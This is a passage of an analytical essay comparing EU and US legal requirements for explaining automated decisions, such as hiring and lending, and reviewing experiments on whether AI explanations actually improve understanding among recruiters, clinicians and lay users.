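But "data subject" can also mean anyone in that position, as "the tenant" does in a tenancy law. On this general reading, the explanation must be intelligible to the sort of people who receive it, which would fit data protection guidance on the average reader. The ruling requires a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", which describes the explanation rather than one reader's response to it. Paragraph 49 requires the controller to take "appropriate measures", which is less than guaranteeing that they succeed. And in paragraph 59 the Court of Justice rejected complex formulas without asking whether CK could follow one, although on a strictly individual reading a formula might have been acceptable for a statistician.

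Advocate General Richard de la Tour's opinion goes somewhat further towards the individual reading. He quoted, and in essence agreed with, an earlier opinion by Advocate General Pikamäe that people should receive information in an intelligible form "in accordance with their needs". He added that the recipient must be able to understand the information fully (point 66) and that the controller must meet its obligation "in each case" (point 76). Yet when he explained why the company need not disclose its algorithm, he referred to people without "particular technical expertise", which is a general category. "Their needs" could likewise mean the needs of lay people as a group.

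The judges cited several points of his opinion, including the one on the right to an explanation, but not the passages on needs or full understanding. This omission is weak evidence that they wanted to avoid a duty to tailor explanations, since courts often leave out points they don't need to decide. They were also less demanding than he was about verification. He thought the information itself should let people check that the method and criteria led to the result. The Court dealt with checking the accuracy of personal data under a different part of Article 15.

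The general reading seems better for the first explanation a controller sends. A controller that rejects thousands of people can't assess each one's reading ability, and nothing in the judgment suggests that it must. The individual reading becomes more persuasive once an applicant replies that she doesn't understand. The controller then knows that she cannot yet contest the decision effectively, and paragraph 56 makes it hard to justify refusing her a simpler version. The Court has not decided whether the controller must provide one.

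Average improvement is the wrong measure on both readings. Suppose a rejection letter makes sense to 85 of 100 applicants. Each of the other 15 has their own right, and on the individual reading the controller has failed them. On the general reading, the controller may have met its duty to all 100, although the confusion of 15 applicants is some evidence that the letter was not as intelligible as it should have been.

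### What lawyers find missing in machine-generated explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts to judge typical explanations against the GDPR. They contacted about 30 specialists, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. The experts acted as legal consultants to a fictional bank, which decided who got a loan using a model the researchers had trained on German credit data.

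Every expert saw a SHAP chart of which information mattered most to the model overall. SHAP splits a prediction into contributions from each piece of information. Each expert also saw two of three explanations of an individual rejection: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of counterfactuals made with the DiCE method, and a pair of rules made with the LORE method, one for the rejection and one for a different outcome.

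| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | Generally no | No | No |
| SHAP, one customer | 8 | Evenly split | Evenly split | Clearly no |
| Counterfactuals (DiCE) | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| Rules (LORE) | 4 | Evenly split | Split between no and unsure | Mixed |

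The experts mainly objected that the chart of the whole model contained nothing about the customer's own case. The individual explanations were better, but the experts still wanted plain text alongside the charts and, in some cases, more detail on how each piece of information had counted. Two interviewees particularly wanted a justification. An explanation might show that low savings led to the rejection without giving any reason why a bank may lawfully reject people on that basis, and a customer who wants to contest the decision may need to argue about that reason. This is also a problem for paragraph 62 of the judgment. The counterfactuals came closest to what it describes, but the experts did not think they allowed a customer to check whether a decision was fair.

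Even these specialists disagreed about what was clear. One thought the rules too difficult for an ordinary bank customer, while another found them clearer than the other explanations. An interviewee doubted that an average user exists. Another expert thought that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, as long as it showed them where to inquire further. That view fits poorly with paragraph 56, although many complaints may well begin that way.

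State and colleagues acknowledge that nine lawyers are too few for the proportions in the table to mean much. No customers took part, so the study is also better evidence about what the law requires than about what customers understand. But when people who work on AI and data protection law find an explanation confusing, most rejected borrowers are unlikely to find it easy.

### From the provider to the applicant

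An employer that buys a hiring tool usually doesn't know how it ranks people, so it depends on the provider for much of what it can tell a rejected applicant. Günther and colleagues suggest that the explanation cards they propose for Article 13 could also help deployers prepare their explanations under Article 86. They drafted one for a loan applicant, using a simple model trained on old German data. It contains advice to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks, and a warning that this works only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account and that a new job or more dependants might change the result. The applicant who planned to save for two years would have needed this kind of warning.

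Article 13 may not require the provider to explain the tool's outputs, so the provider might supply only a general description. The employer could then explain what role the ranking played in its decision, but not why the tool ranked this applicant 90th.

Even a good output explanation has to reach the applicant through the employer's staff. In the invented test of the "What if?" display, 15 of 100 recruiters understood the ranking less well with the display than without it. If one of them writes to a rejected applicant, the letter may clearly state the wrong reason. The applicant would have no way to notice the error, and might contest the wrong point or not contest the decision.

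The provider's material may also meet a recruiter's needs but not an applicant's. "With a language certificate, this applicant would have come fourth" helps a recruiter reviewing one list. The applicant may read it as advice for next time, but the next vacancy will attract different competitors, and a certificate might not be enough to come fourth among them.

CK received information that contradicted her real profile, even though the company that owed her the explanation had calculated the score itself. With a hiring tool, the provider builds the ranking and the employer has to explain the decision. Article 86 gives the applicant a claim only against the employer, who may be unable to tell whether the provider's material is wrong.

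## What does the US Blueprint expect when audiences differ, and do any binding US rules ask the same?

The Blueprint covers recruiters and rejected applicants in one sentence, whereas EU law deals with them in separate articles and makes different companies responsible for informing them. Under the Blueprint, explanations should be "technically valid, meaningful and useful to you", where "you" is the person an automated system affects, and also to operators and anyone else who needs to understand the system. Nobody can enforce this, but it is more specific than Article 13 or Article 86 about what to do when readers differ.

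### Separate explanations for separate audiences

In the Blueprint's technical companion, the White House divides the principle into smaller expectations, one of which is that each explanation should target a specific audience and name that audience. The explanation for the subject of a decision might differ from the one for an advocate, an expert or a decision maker. One of the companion's examples shows why an advocate might need an explanation. A lawyer could not find out why an older client with disabilities had lost home care until a witness in court mentioned that the state had adopted a new algorithm.

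Each explanation should also state its purpose and be tailored to it. A job applicant who only wants to know whether anyone read her application may need just one sentence. If she wants to dispute the rejection, she needs to know which facts about her affected the decision and whether the employer had them right.

The companion defines "explanation" broadly, as any mechanism "that allows the recipient to build the necessary understanding and intuitions" for the stated purpose. It need not be a plain-language statement about causes. A phone call with a recruiter could count, as could a page where the applicant changes an entry and watches the ranking move. Because the definition depends on what the recipient can do with the explanation, a "What if?" display that leaves a recruiter with false beliefs about the ranking is arguably not an explanation for that recruiter, even if it is accurate.

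When a risk assessment finds that the consequences are high, the Blueprint expects developers to use only fully transparent models, whose whole behaviour they can explain in advance. Its examples are criminal justice and some public-sector settings, so it is unclear whether this expectation would cover a hiring tool.

The Blueprint allows an explanation to simplify if it accurately reflects what led to the decision and the simplification is "scientifically supportable". Where appropriate, the explanation should include error ranges, balanced against the clutter they add. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose, which show bands of possible changes, roughly fit this description.

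Developers and deployers should also assess their explanations, for instance through user testing, to ensure that people who use the system or are affected by it can find them easily, read them quickly, and "understand and act on them". The explanations should suit the audience's language and reading level and be accessible to people with disabilities. Some readers may need them on paper or a physical sign instead of a web page. The White House separately asks for an assessment of how well each explanation suits its purpose and audience.

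The results should be public whenever possible, in plain-language summary reports on how clear, valid and accessible the explanations are. An employer comparing hiring tools could then read that the "What if?" display misled 15 of 100 recruiters in the provider's own test. Article 13 does not expressly require the provider to disclose that figure.

### How far the Blueprint protects the readers an explanation fails

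It seems clear from the text that a provider falls short if it shows recruiters and applicants the same untested "What if?" display, even if the display helps most people. The provider hasn't chosen an audience or a purpose, and it has no evidence that either group understands the display.

It is harder to judge a provider that designed the display for recruiters, tested it on 100 of them and found that it improved the decisions of 60 but misled 15. Some of the Blueprint's wording counts against the provider. Testing is meant to "ensure" understanding, a stronger word than "enable" in Article 13, and the passage has no qualifier such as "most people". The Blueprint also defines equity as the fair treatment of "all individuals" and calls for developers to evaluate harms to individuals as well as to communities. On that view, the better decisions do not cancel the harm to applicants whose files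 the 15 misjudged.

But the Blueprint's expectations about explanations concern audiences, not individuals. A "reading level appropriate for the audience" means one level for many readers, some of whom will find the text too hard. The 15 recruiters are not a separate audience unless they share something the provider could identify in advance, such as no experience with ranking software. The Blueprint also expects explanations to be brief, and any simplification will leave out something that some reader needed. Its protective measures in general should be proportionate to the harm at stake.

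The companion also does not specify how many people to test, what score they should reach or what share of them may fail. The provider states the purpose of its own explanation, so it can choose a modest one that is easier to achieve. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and found that they often rested on "coarse notions" of explanation, partly because there is no consensus on what makes an explanation valid. The Blueprint's distinctions between audiences and purposes are not coarse, but its lack of thresholds leaves the provider with the kind of discretion that worried Nannini, Balayn and Smith.

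The Blueprint is therefore best read as calling for a process in which a provider finds out who misunderstands its explanation, tries to fix the problem, and reports what remains. A provider that discovered the 15 misled recruiters and sold the display unchanged would fall short. It would probably meet the Blueprint's expectations if it redesigned the display, tested it again and published the finding that three in 100 still misread it, even though those three would be no better off.

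### Lenders must give reasons, whether or not borrowers follow them

US lenders had to explain refusals long before the Blueprint. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Credit Reporting Act require them, in certain circumstances, to send an "adverse action" notice to people they turn down. The White House cites these notices as an example of the Blueprint's principle in practice. According to its 2022 summary, anyone who refuses credit because of information in a credit report must send a notice that includes the reasons. Lenders that offer worse terms because of a credit report must either tell borrowers so or give them their credit score.

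In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, applied this to algorithms. It said that "every applicant" whom a lender refuses has a right to a specific explanation, even when the lender uses a complex algorithm it does not understand.

Each applicant has a right to receive specific reasons for a refusal, and compliance depends primarily on what the notice says. Neither the White House's summary nor the bureau's statement requires a lender to check whether anyone understood the reasons. If 15 applicants in 100 misread an accurate notice, the lender has still told all 100 why it refused them.

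Both acts still bind lenders, and Colorado's legislature built on them in 2026. The bureau's statement is less secure than the acts because the bureau can withdraw it without Congress.

These rules don't cover most hiring, but they do apply to employers that use consumer reports, such as background checks from a reporting agency. In an example from Colorado's regulators, an employer's software uses such a report to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the employer sends the other 77 notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. An employer whose tool reads only the applications would probably not have to send these notices.

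### Colorado's law is close to the Blueprint, but its rules are unfinished

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law covers decisions from 1 January 2027 in fields such as employment, lending, housing and insurance.

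The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when an automated system materially influences such a decision. If the decision goes against the affected person, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also explain how to request more information, correct wrong personal data and ask for human review, which it has to offer only as far as is commercially reasonable.

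The act does not expressly require the deployer to give reasons. The statement "We rejected your application after software ranked it 90th and a recruiter read only the top 20" arguably describes both the decision and the system's role, but it does not explain why the application ranked 90th.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed in August, would fill this gap by requiring deployers to state the principal reasons specifically. A deployer could cite "credit score and length of employment", for example, but could not just refer to its internal standards. If a score was among the reasons, the deployer would have to disclose it in the letter and identify the personal data behind it. If an application failed because information was missing, the deployer would have to list what the applicant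 should have supplied.

Under the same draft, a deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons does not comply. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that employers could not use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor cannot produce those reasons. An EU employer whose provider does not cooperate may be able to explain only the ranking's role, whereas the Colorado draft would require an employer in the same position to stop using the tool.

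These requirements concern content. One of the draft's sample letters tells a software developer that she did not get a promotion because of her performance scores over six years and her result on a technical assessment. She would understand the letter but would not learn from it whether the assessment alone ruled her out, or how much better she would have had to do.

Another provision in the August draft does require letters to be understandable "considering the vulnerabilities or unique characteristics" of the recipient. Read literally, this requires more tailoring to the individual than anything in the Blueprint. But its only example is using plain language and avoiding jargon, which an employer can do once for all its applicants. The provision does not mention testing. As with the GDPR, an applicant's individual needs probably matter more once she has told the employer that she cannot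 understand its letter.

The act seems to use an ordinary reader as its benchmark. It authorises standards for describing the system's role in a way that is "reasonably understandable to a consumer", wording that resembles the reasonable-consumer test in US consumer law.

It treats the people who work with a system similarly. The developer's documentation must be "reasonably understandable to a deployer". Human reviewers must have training and enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, input types and principal factors. They must not simply default to the output. A reviewer could still misread the information an employer supplies, although the training requirement and the ban on defaulting offer some protection.

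The August wording may change. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Business groups complained at the hearing about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC testified that the draft was a positive step but left deployers ways to avoid responsibility. The Colorado Attorney General's office must adopt the rules before 1 January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. It appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026.

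A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was already suspended because of the lawsuit, though this may apply only to the 2024 law that the suit challenged. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date in *A view from DC*, a comparison of the Colorado and California rules for a privacy professionals' association.

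Early enforcement may be lenient. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw wanted a binding grace period of at least a year. A letter that confuses some applicants despite a company's honest effort to be clear is unlikely to count as egregious.

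Only the attorney general can enforce the act. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that people whose rights a company violates cannot sue under it, and that many industries are exempt. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a problem first, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A provider or employer that tested its explanations and ignored the bad results might struggle to argue that it did not know.

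### In California, it matters whether the reviewer understands the output

California's regulations on automated decision-making are final and take effect on the same day as Colorado's act. They fall under the state's consumer privacy law, so they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households.

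According to Zweifel-Keegan, these businesses must notify people before using such a system for a significant decision. The notice must cover the types of personal information that affect the output, how the business uses the output, and what role a human plays. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, what it produced, and how the business used the result. This is more than the Colorado act requires on its own, but people have to request it. These requirements again specify what businesses must disclose, and Zweifel-Keegan mentions no duty to test whether people understand it.

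A human reviewer's comprehension helps determine whether the regulations apply at all. They cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A system does not meet that test if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses the output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

An employer whose recruiters understand the hiring tool's ranking and check it properly may therefore stay outside the regulations. If 15 of its 100 recruiters misread the ranking, their decisions might count as automated, and the applicants they reject would gain rights that other applicants lack. This is an inference, and a regulator might accept training as proof that a recruiter "knows how" to interpret the output. Still, the possibility gives employers a reason to care about recruiters who don't understand an explanation.

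Employers can't avoid Colorado's rules as simply. Under the October draft, as Crenshaw describes it, a system is presumed to have influenced a decision if the reviewer saw its output and the decision matched it. The employer can rebut this presumption, for example with evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption also applies when a careful recruiter happens to agree with the software.

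California also requires businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human with authority to overturn them. Hiring tools are exempt from this requirement if they only assess ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate. Many rejected applicants may therefore be able to request an explanation but not demand a human appeal.

### The duty to give reasons survives better than the duty to test them

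Few of the Blueprint's expectations have a complete counterpart in these rules. The nearest equivalents are as follows.

| Blueprint expectation | Nearest binding or proposed US rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the individual outcome | Federal credit notices; Colorado's draft rules; California's access right | The Colorado act alone does not expressly require reasons |
| Plain, understandable language | Colorado's act and draft rules | A measure of understanding |
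| Access for people with disabilities and in suitable languages | Colorado's act, including for people with limited English | A suitable reading level for each audience |
| Different explanations for different audiences | Colorado's separate duties towards deployers, human reviewers and affected people | Any assessment of how well each version works |
| Accurate explanations | Colorado's draft rules | Error ranges |
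| Fully transparent models where risk is high | None apparent | The whole expectation |
| User testing | None apparent | The whole expectation |
| Public reports on how clear the explanations are | Colorado's duty to keep compliance records for three years | Publication, and any duty to measure clarity |

The requirements to give reasons and use plain language are the easiest to enforce, because a regulator can check them by reading the letter. Finding out whether applicants understand the letter requires asking them. The Blueprint assigns that task to the organisations that build and use the system, but none of the binding rules clearly does.

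User tests could still matter as evidence. If Colorado's attorney general challenged a letter as hard to understand, a test would help the employer's defence if most applicants understood the letter, and the attorney general's case if many did not. Because employers have no duty to test, some may prefer not to have this evidence.

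## Whom do AI explanations help in experiments?

No binding US rule clearly requires companies to test explanations on the people who read them, but researchers have run many such tests. Kalff and Simbeck's test is still the closest to an Article 13 case because its participants were HR managers, the sort of people who use hiring tools at work.

After the 410 managers had judged the plain recruiting dashboard, the researchers randomly gave each of them one of the three versions with explanations: important features (136 managers), "What if?" (138) or model criteria (136). Both times, the managers rated the dashboard's quality and answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five factual statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". The number of correct answers measures their objective understanding, as opposed to how well they feel they understand the system.

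The managers also rated their own AI literacy on 15 statements, such as that they could explain how AI applications make decisions. Kalff and Simbeck divided the scale into three equal intervals, which put 91 managers in the low group, 185 in the medium group and 134 in the high group. The table shows each group's average number of correct answers, first without and then with the explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

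| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| "What if?" | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Model criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Explanations showing important features helped the high-literacy managers a great deal and made no clear difference to the others. "What if?" explanations lowered the low-literacy managers' scores, and explanations showing the model criteria lowered everyone's.

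If the managers who saw important features had the same mix of literacy as the whole sample, they gained about half a correct answer on average, and over 90% of that gain came from the high-literacy group. A provider that reported only the average would describe an improvement that most of these managers did not experience.

The scores were also low in absolute terms. Guessing at random among three answers would get 1.67 out of five right on average. The high-literacy managers started only slightly above that, and even with the most successful explanation they got about a third of the answers wrong. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the output, so even a large improvement may not be enough.

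### How far to trust the differences between groups

The literacy groups are based on managers' ratings of their own AI literacy. In all three parts of the experiment, before seeing any explanation, managers who rated their literacy as high did worse on the factual questions than those who rated it as low. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence. An employer that wants to know which recruiters will benefit from an explanation therefore probably can't find out by asking them how much they know about AI.

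No group saw the plain dashboard twice, so part of the decline with the model criteria could have happened because the managers were tired or less careful the second time. That can't easily account for the differences between the three explanations, because every manager saw the explained version second. An explanation might also make people reluctant to answer "you can't tell", even when that is correct, but the published averages don't show whether this happened.

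The group with the largest gain in the table started from an unusually low score. The high-literacy managers who would later see important features averaged 1.98 correct answers on the plain dashboard, compared with 2.29 and 2.48 for high-literacy managers in the other two parts of the experiment. Nobody had seen an explanation yet, so the explanations can't have caused this gap. Kalff and Simbeck call the result "astonishing" and say that some bias may have affected this group. A group that scores unusually low by chance also tends to score closer to the average next time (regression to the mean). Had this group started at 2.4, roughly the average of the other two, it would have gained a little under one correct answer instead of 1.37, which would still be the largest change in the table.

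The low-literacy results come from only 91 managers, about 30 for each of the three explanations. The researchers also ran nine tests on these scores, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. A strict correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by nine, giving about 0.0056. Only two of the five significant results meet that threshold: the gain from important features in the high-literacy group and the loss from the model criteria in the medium-literacy group. The finding that "What if?" misled low-literacy managers (p = 0.031) does not meet it, so it is better treated as a warning than as an established fact.

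More generally, a significant change in one subgroup but not in another doesn't show that the two subgroups differ. In the "What if?" row, scores fell by 0.57 among managers with low AI literacy and by 0.27 among those with medium literacy. Only the first change is significant, but each change was tested only against zero, not against the other. The row therefore doesn't show that counterfactuals harm people with low AI literacy but not those with medium literacy.

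The published p-values allow a rough comparison. They imply a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 0.26 for the low-literacy change and 0.17 for the medium-literacy one. The difference between the two changes, and its standard error, are then:

difference = 0.57 − 0.27 = 0.30

standard error = √(0.26² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.31

A difference of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The same calculation for important features gives a difference of 1.17 between the high- and medium-literacy managers, with a standard error of about 0.33, which is much harder to attribute to chance. These figures are approximate, because Kalff and Simbeck used a test based on ranks rather than averages. The second comparison is also affected by the odd starting score. Still, the figures suggest that AI literacy mattered for important features, while the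 difference between low and medium literacy for "What if?" is unproven.

The usual way to test whether an explanation's effect differs between groups is an interaction test. Kalff and Simbeck report only tests within each group.

Group averages also can't show how many people an explanation helped. An unchanged average could mean that nobody's score changed, or that half the group improved and half got worse. A regulator would need individual results, like those in the invented test where "What if?" misled 15 of 100 recruiters, to know how many people misunderstood a display.

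### Feeling better informed while understanding less

The managers' ratings of the dashboard did not match their answers. Kalff and Simbeck asked them how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful the dashboard was, and whether they could act on the information. On average, all three explanations raised these ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The medium-literacy managers who saw the model criteria rated the dashboard about half a point higher than before, but got about half an answer fewer right. A provider that surveyed only its customers' satisfaction would have concluded that all three explanations worked.

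Kalff and Simbeck conclude that the perceived benefit was concentrated among managers with at least moderate literacy. This conclusion also comes from comparing significant with non-significant results. Low-literacy managers' ratings rose too, by 0.2 to 0.3 points. There were half as many of them as medium-literacy managers, so a real increase would have been harder to detect.

The gap between perceived and objective understanding also appears with a much simpler system. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 online workers study a program that classified sentences by mood and then predict its decisions. Some saw no explanation. Others saw how much each word had counted, either as coloured highlighting or as a bar chart. Both formats conveyed the same information, but the highlighting made the program feel more predictable. Neither format significantly changed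 how well people predicted the program's decisions. When the researchers made the program behave more randomly, people predicted its decisions less well but found it about as predictable as before.

Across all participants, the correlation between feeling able to predict the program and actually predicting it was 0.05, close to zero. But in a fuller analysis that accounted for trust, time spent and other factors, people who found the program more predictable did predict it moderately better, and people who trusted it more predicted it worse.

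Explanations that are harder to understand may also lead to better decisions. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people with little experience of lending to accept or reject eight loan applications. Each group had either no AI, an AI's prediction alone, or a prediction with one of four kinds of explanation. People given counterfactuals rated them harder to understand than other people rated feature-based explanations, but seem to have made better decisions. The improvement narrowly missed the strict threshold Cau and Spano had set for their main test (p = 0.015, against 0.01). An analysis they ran afterwards gave stronger evidence, and in it the benefit appears to have come mainly from applications the AI got wrong.

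That would be the most useful kind of benefit for human oversight, and it is nearly the opposite of what the low-literacy HR managers experienced with "What if?". The difference may be due to the tasks. The loan participants practiced on eight cases with feedback before making decisions, while the HR managers answered questions about a screen they had just seen for the first time. It is too early to call counterfactuals good or bad for beginners in general.

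People who understand an AI better do not necessarily make better decisions, as an experiment on house prices illustrates. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 online participants to receive no explanation, scores for each feature's importance, or one of two kinds of counterfactual. A "point" counterfactual named one set of changes to the house that would have lowered the AI's price estimate by €50,000, while an "interval" counterfactual gave a range of values for each feature.

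For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's price and any explanation their group received, then estimated the true price. Those with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than those with no explanation. The other two types of explanation did not significantly reduce errors, though point counterfactuals came close to significance (p = 0.079). Participants then estimated what the AI would predict for 20 more houses, and no group did better than the others. In the last part, people who had seen intervals were more likely to let the AI set the price instead of setting it themselves, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

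Röber and colleagues interpret the smaller errors as better understanding of the model, but the intervals may just as well have led people to stay closer to the AI's price. That was often sensible here, since participants' own estimates tended to be worse, but it wouldn't help a recruiter notice a bad ranking. The researchers also call intervals clearly superior to the other explanations, although they found no significant difference between the explanation types. This repeats the mistake of treating a significant result for one and a non-significant result for another as proof that the two differ, this time with explanations rather than groups of people.

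The result is mildly encouraging for the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose, which also show ranges. Ranges seem to help people use a prediction, but there is no evidence yet that they help people anticipate what the model will do.

People may like explanations that don't inform them partly because they prefer to hear what they already believe. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people in the United States to rank six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan. About one in five justified their ranking by whether the explanation mentioned a factor they thought important or unnecessary, with comments such as "income matters". Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe how a doctor can follow flawed advice because the explanation agrees with the doctor's own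 view of the case, even though the model works differently. They call the result an "illusion of understanding".

### Experience with AI is not the same as experience of the job

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel did run interaction tests in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026). In August 2026 they showed 128 online participants seven charts explaining AI predictions, including a prediction of a person's job from a short biography. Each participant saw every chart twice, once by itself and once with a text in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, described how to read the chart and what it meant in that case. With the text, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale.

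People who rarely used explanation tools gained most. The increase shrank by about 0.16 points with each step up the frequency-of-use scale, and the interaction was highly significant. An interaction test is better evidence for a subgroup effect than separate tests within each group. The pattern is the reverse of that in the HR experiment, where the managers with low AI literacy showed the least clear gains in perceived quality. Perhaps a plain text suits beginners better than another element on a dashboard, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

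The result has several weaknesses. Frequent users of explanation tools started with higher ratings, so they had less room to improve on a five-point scale. About 59% of participants said they used such tools at least weekly, which seems implausibly high for members of the public, and some may have misunderstood the question. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, although the average gain among them was about the same. Most importantly, Truss and colleagues asked participants whether they understood but did not test them, so the larger gain among beginners may reflect more confidence without more understanding.

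The texts also raised trust in the predictions by 0.26 points. At least one of them included the claim that such displays had raised factory inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which is a reason for trust unrelated to understanding the chart.

Studies of clinicians usually compare people by their clinical experience, not their experience with AI. In a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, described in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a less reassuring study, in which Xu and colleagues gave lay people and primary care doctors explanations of AI diagnoses of skin conditions. The explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow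 a machine even when it is wrong, while experienced doctors were better at resisting bad advice.

Both findings could result from the same behaviour. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a junior doctor working alone is right in 60. If an explanation persuades the junior doctor to accept every recommendation, the doctor's accuracy rises to 80%, and a study would report a large benefit for beginners. But the doctor would then miss all 20 of the AI's errors, including any he or she would have caught alone. An expert who is right in 85 cases and rejects some of the AI's mistakes would show little improvement. Article 14 expects the people in charge of oversight to be able to disregard or reverse an output. By that standard, the expert uses the explanation better, even though the junior doctor gained more from it.

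An average accuracy score can hide the errors that oversight is supposed to catch. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but much of the increase occurred when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. People relied more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones, but they were best at telling them apart when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

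Professional training doesn't always stop people from trusting an AI's mistakes. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. The survey was small, and physicians who trust a diagnosis in a questionnaire might not treat a patient based on it.

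The newest studies in working clinics are too small to show which doctors benefit. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that AI assistance raised diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points in a kidney department, but the comparison included only eight clinicians and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.619). The study also found a large difference in how long junior clinicians spent on their tasks, but that result is based on three people. Because the study tested the assistant as a whole, even a conclusive result would not have shown the effect of its explanations alone.

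Novices may also be easier to satisfy. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated a tool's explanations somewhat higher than experts did, and experts more often wanted further detail. The difference in ratings was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.082), and the ratings measured satisfaction, not understanding.

For the hiring tool, "experienced recruiter" could therefore mean someone who knows how ranking software works or someone who knows what makes a good applicant. The first might be better at reading a list of important features, and the second at noticing that the applicant ranked ninth should have been third. No experiment described here tested both abilities in the same recruiters.

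### Education, age and the inclination to deliberate

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Some early studies suggested that people who score highly on it benefit more from explanations. According to Cau and Spano, a 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina found that people with a high need for cognition learned more about nutrition from explanations than others did. A 2023 experiment with mazes found no such difference.

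In Cau and Spano's own loan experiment, participants with a high need for cognition were also no more accurate than those with a low one (p = 0.78), and they did not find the task less demanding. Schuff and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking felt somewhat better able to predict the mood classifier's output, but their predictions were not significantly more accurate.

The researchers compared how well each kind of person performed overall, so these results don't show that explanations work equally well for both. Suppose deliberate thinkers would have got five loans right without explanations and other people six, and both got six with explanations. Their final scores would be equal, although the explanations had helped only the deliberate thinkers. To detect this, a study has to test whether the effect of explanations varies with the trait.

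The same objection applies to a finding about gender. In the house-price experiment, women made smaller errors than men and relied more on the AI, even after Röber and colleagues accounted for education, age and experience with AI. Women could have done better overall even if the explanations helped men and women equally, though Röber and colleagues discuss the finding as a possible difference in how effective explanations are.

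Truss and colleagues ran the only direct test of education and found no sign that it affected how much the AI-written texts improved perceived understanding (p = 0.69). The texts raised trust more among people with higher degrees, but the researchers treat this result as exploratory. However, 89% of their participants had a bachelor's or master's degree, and only three participants in the house-price experiment had stopped at high school. These studies provide some evidence about whether a master's degree helps more than a bachelor's, but almost none about applicants for warehouse or care work, many of whom left school at 16 or 18 and may receive an explanation of why software ranked them too low.

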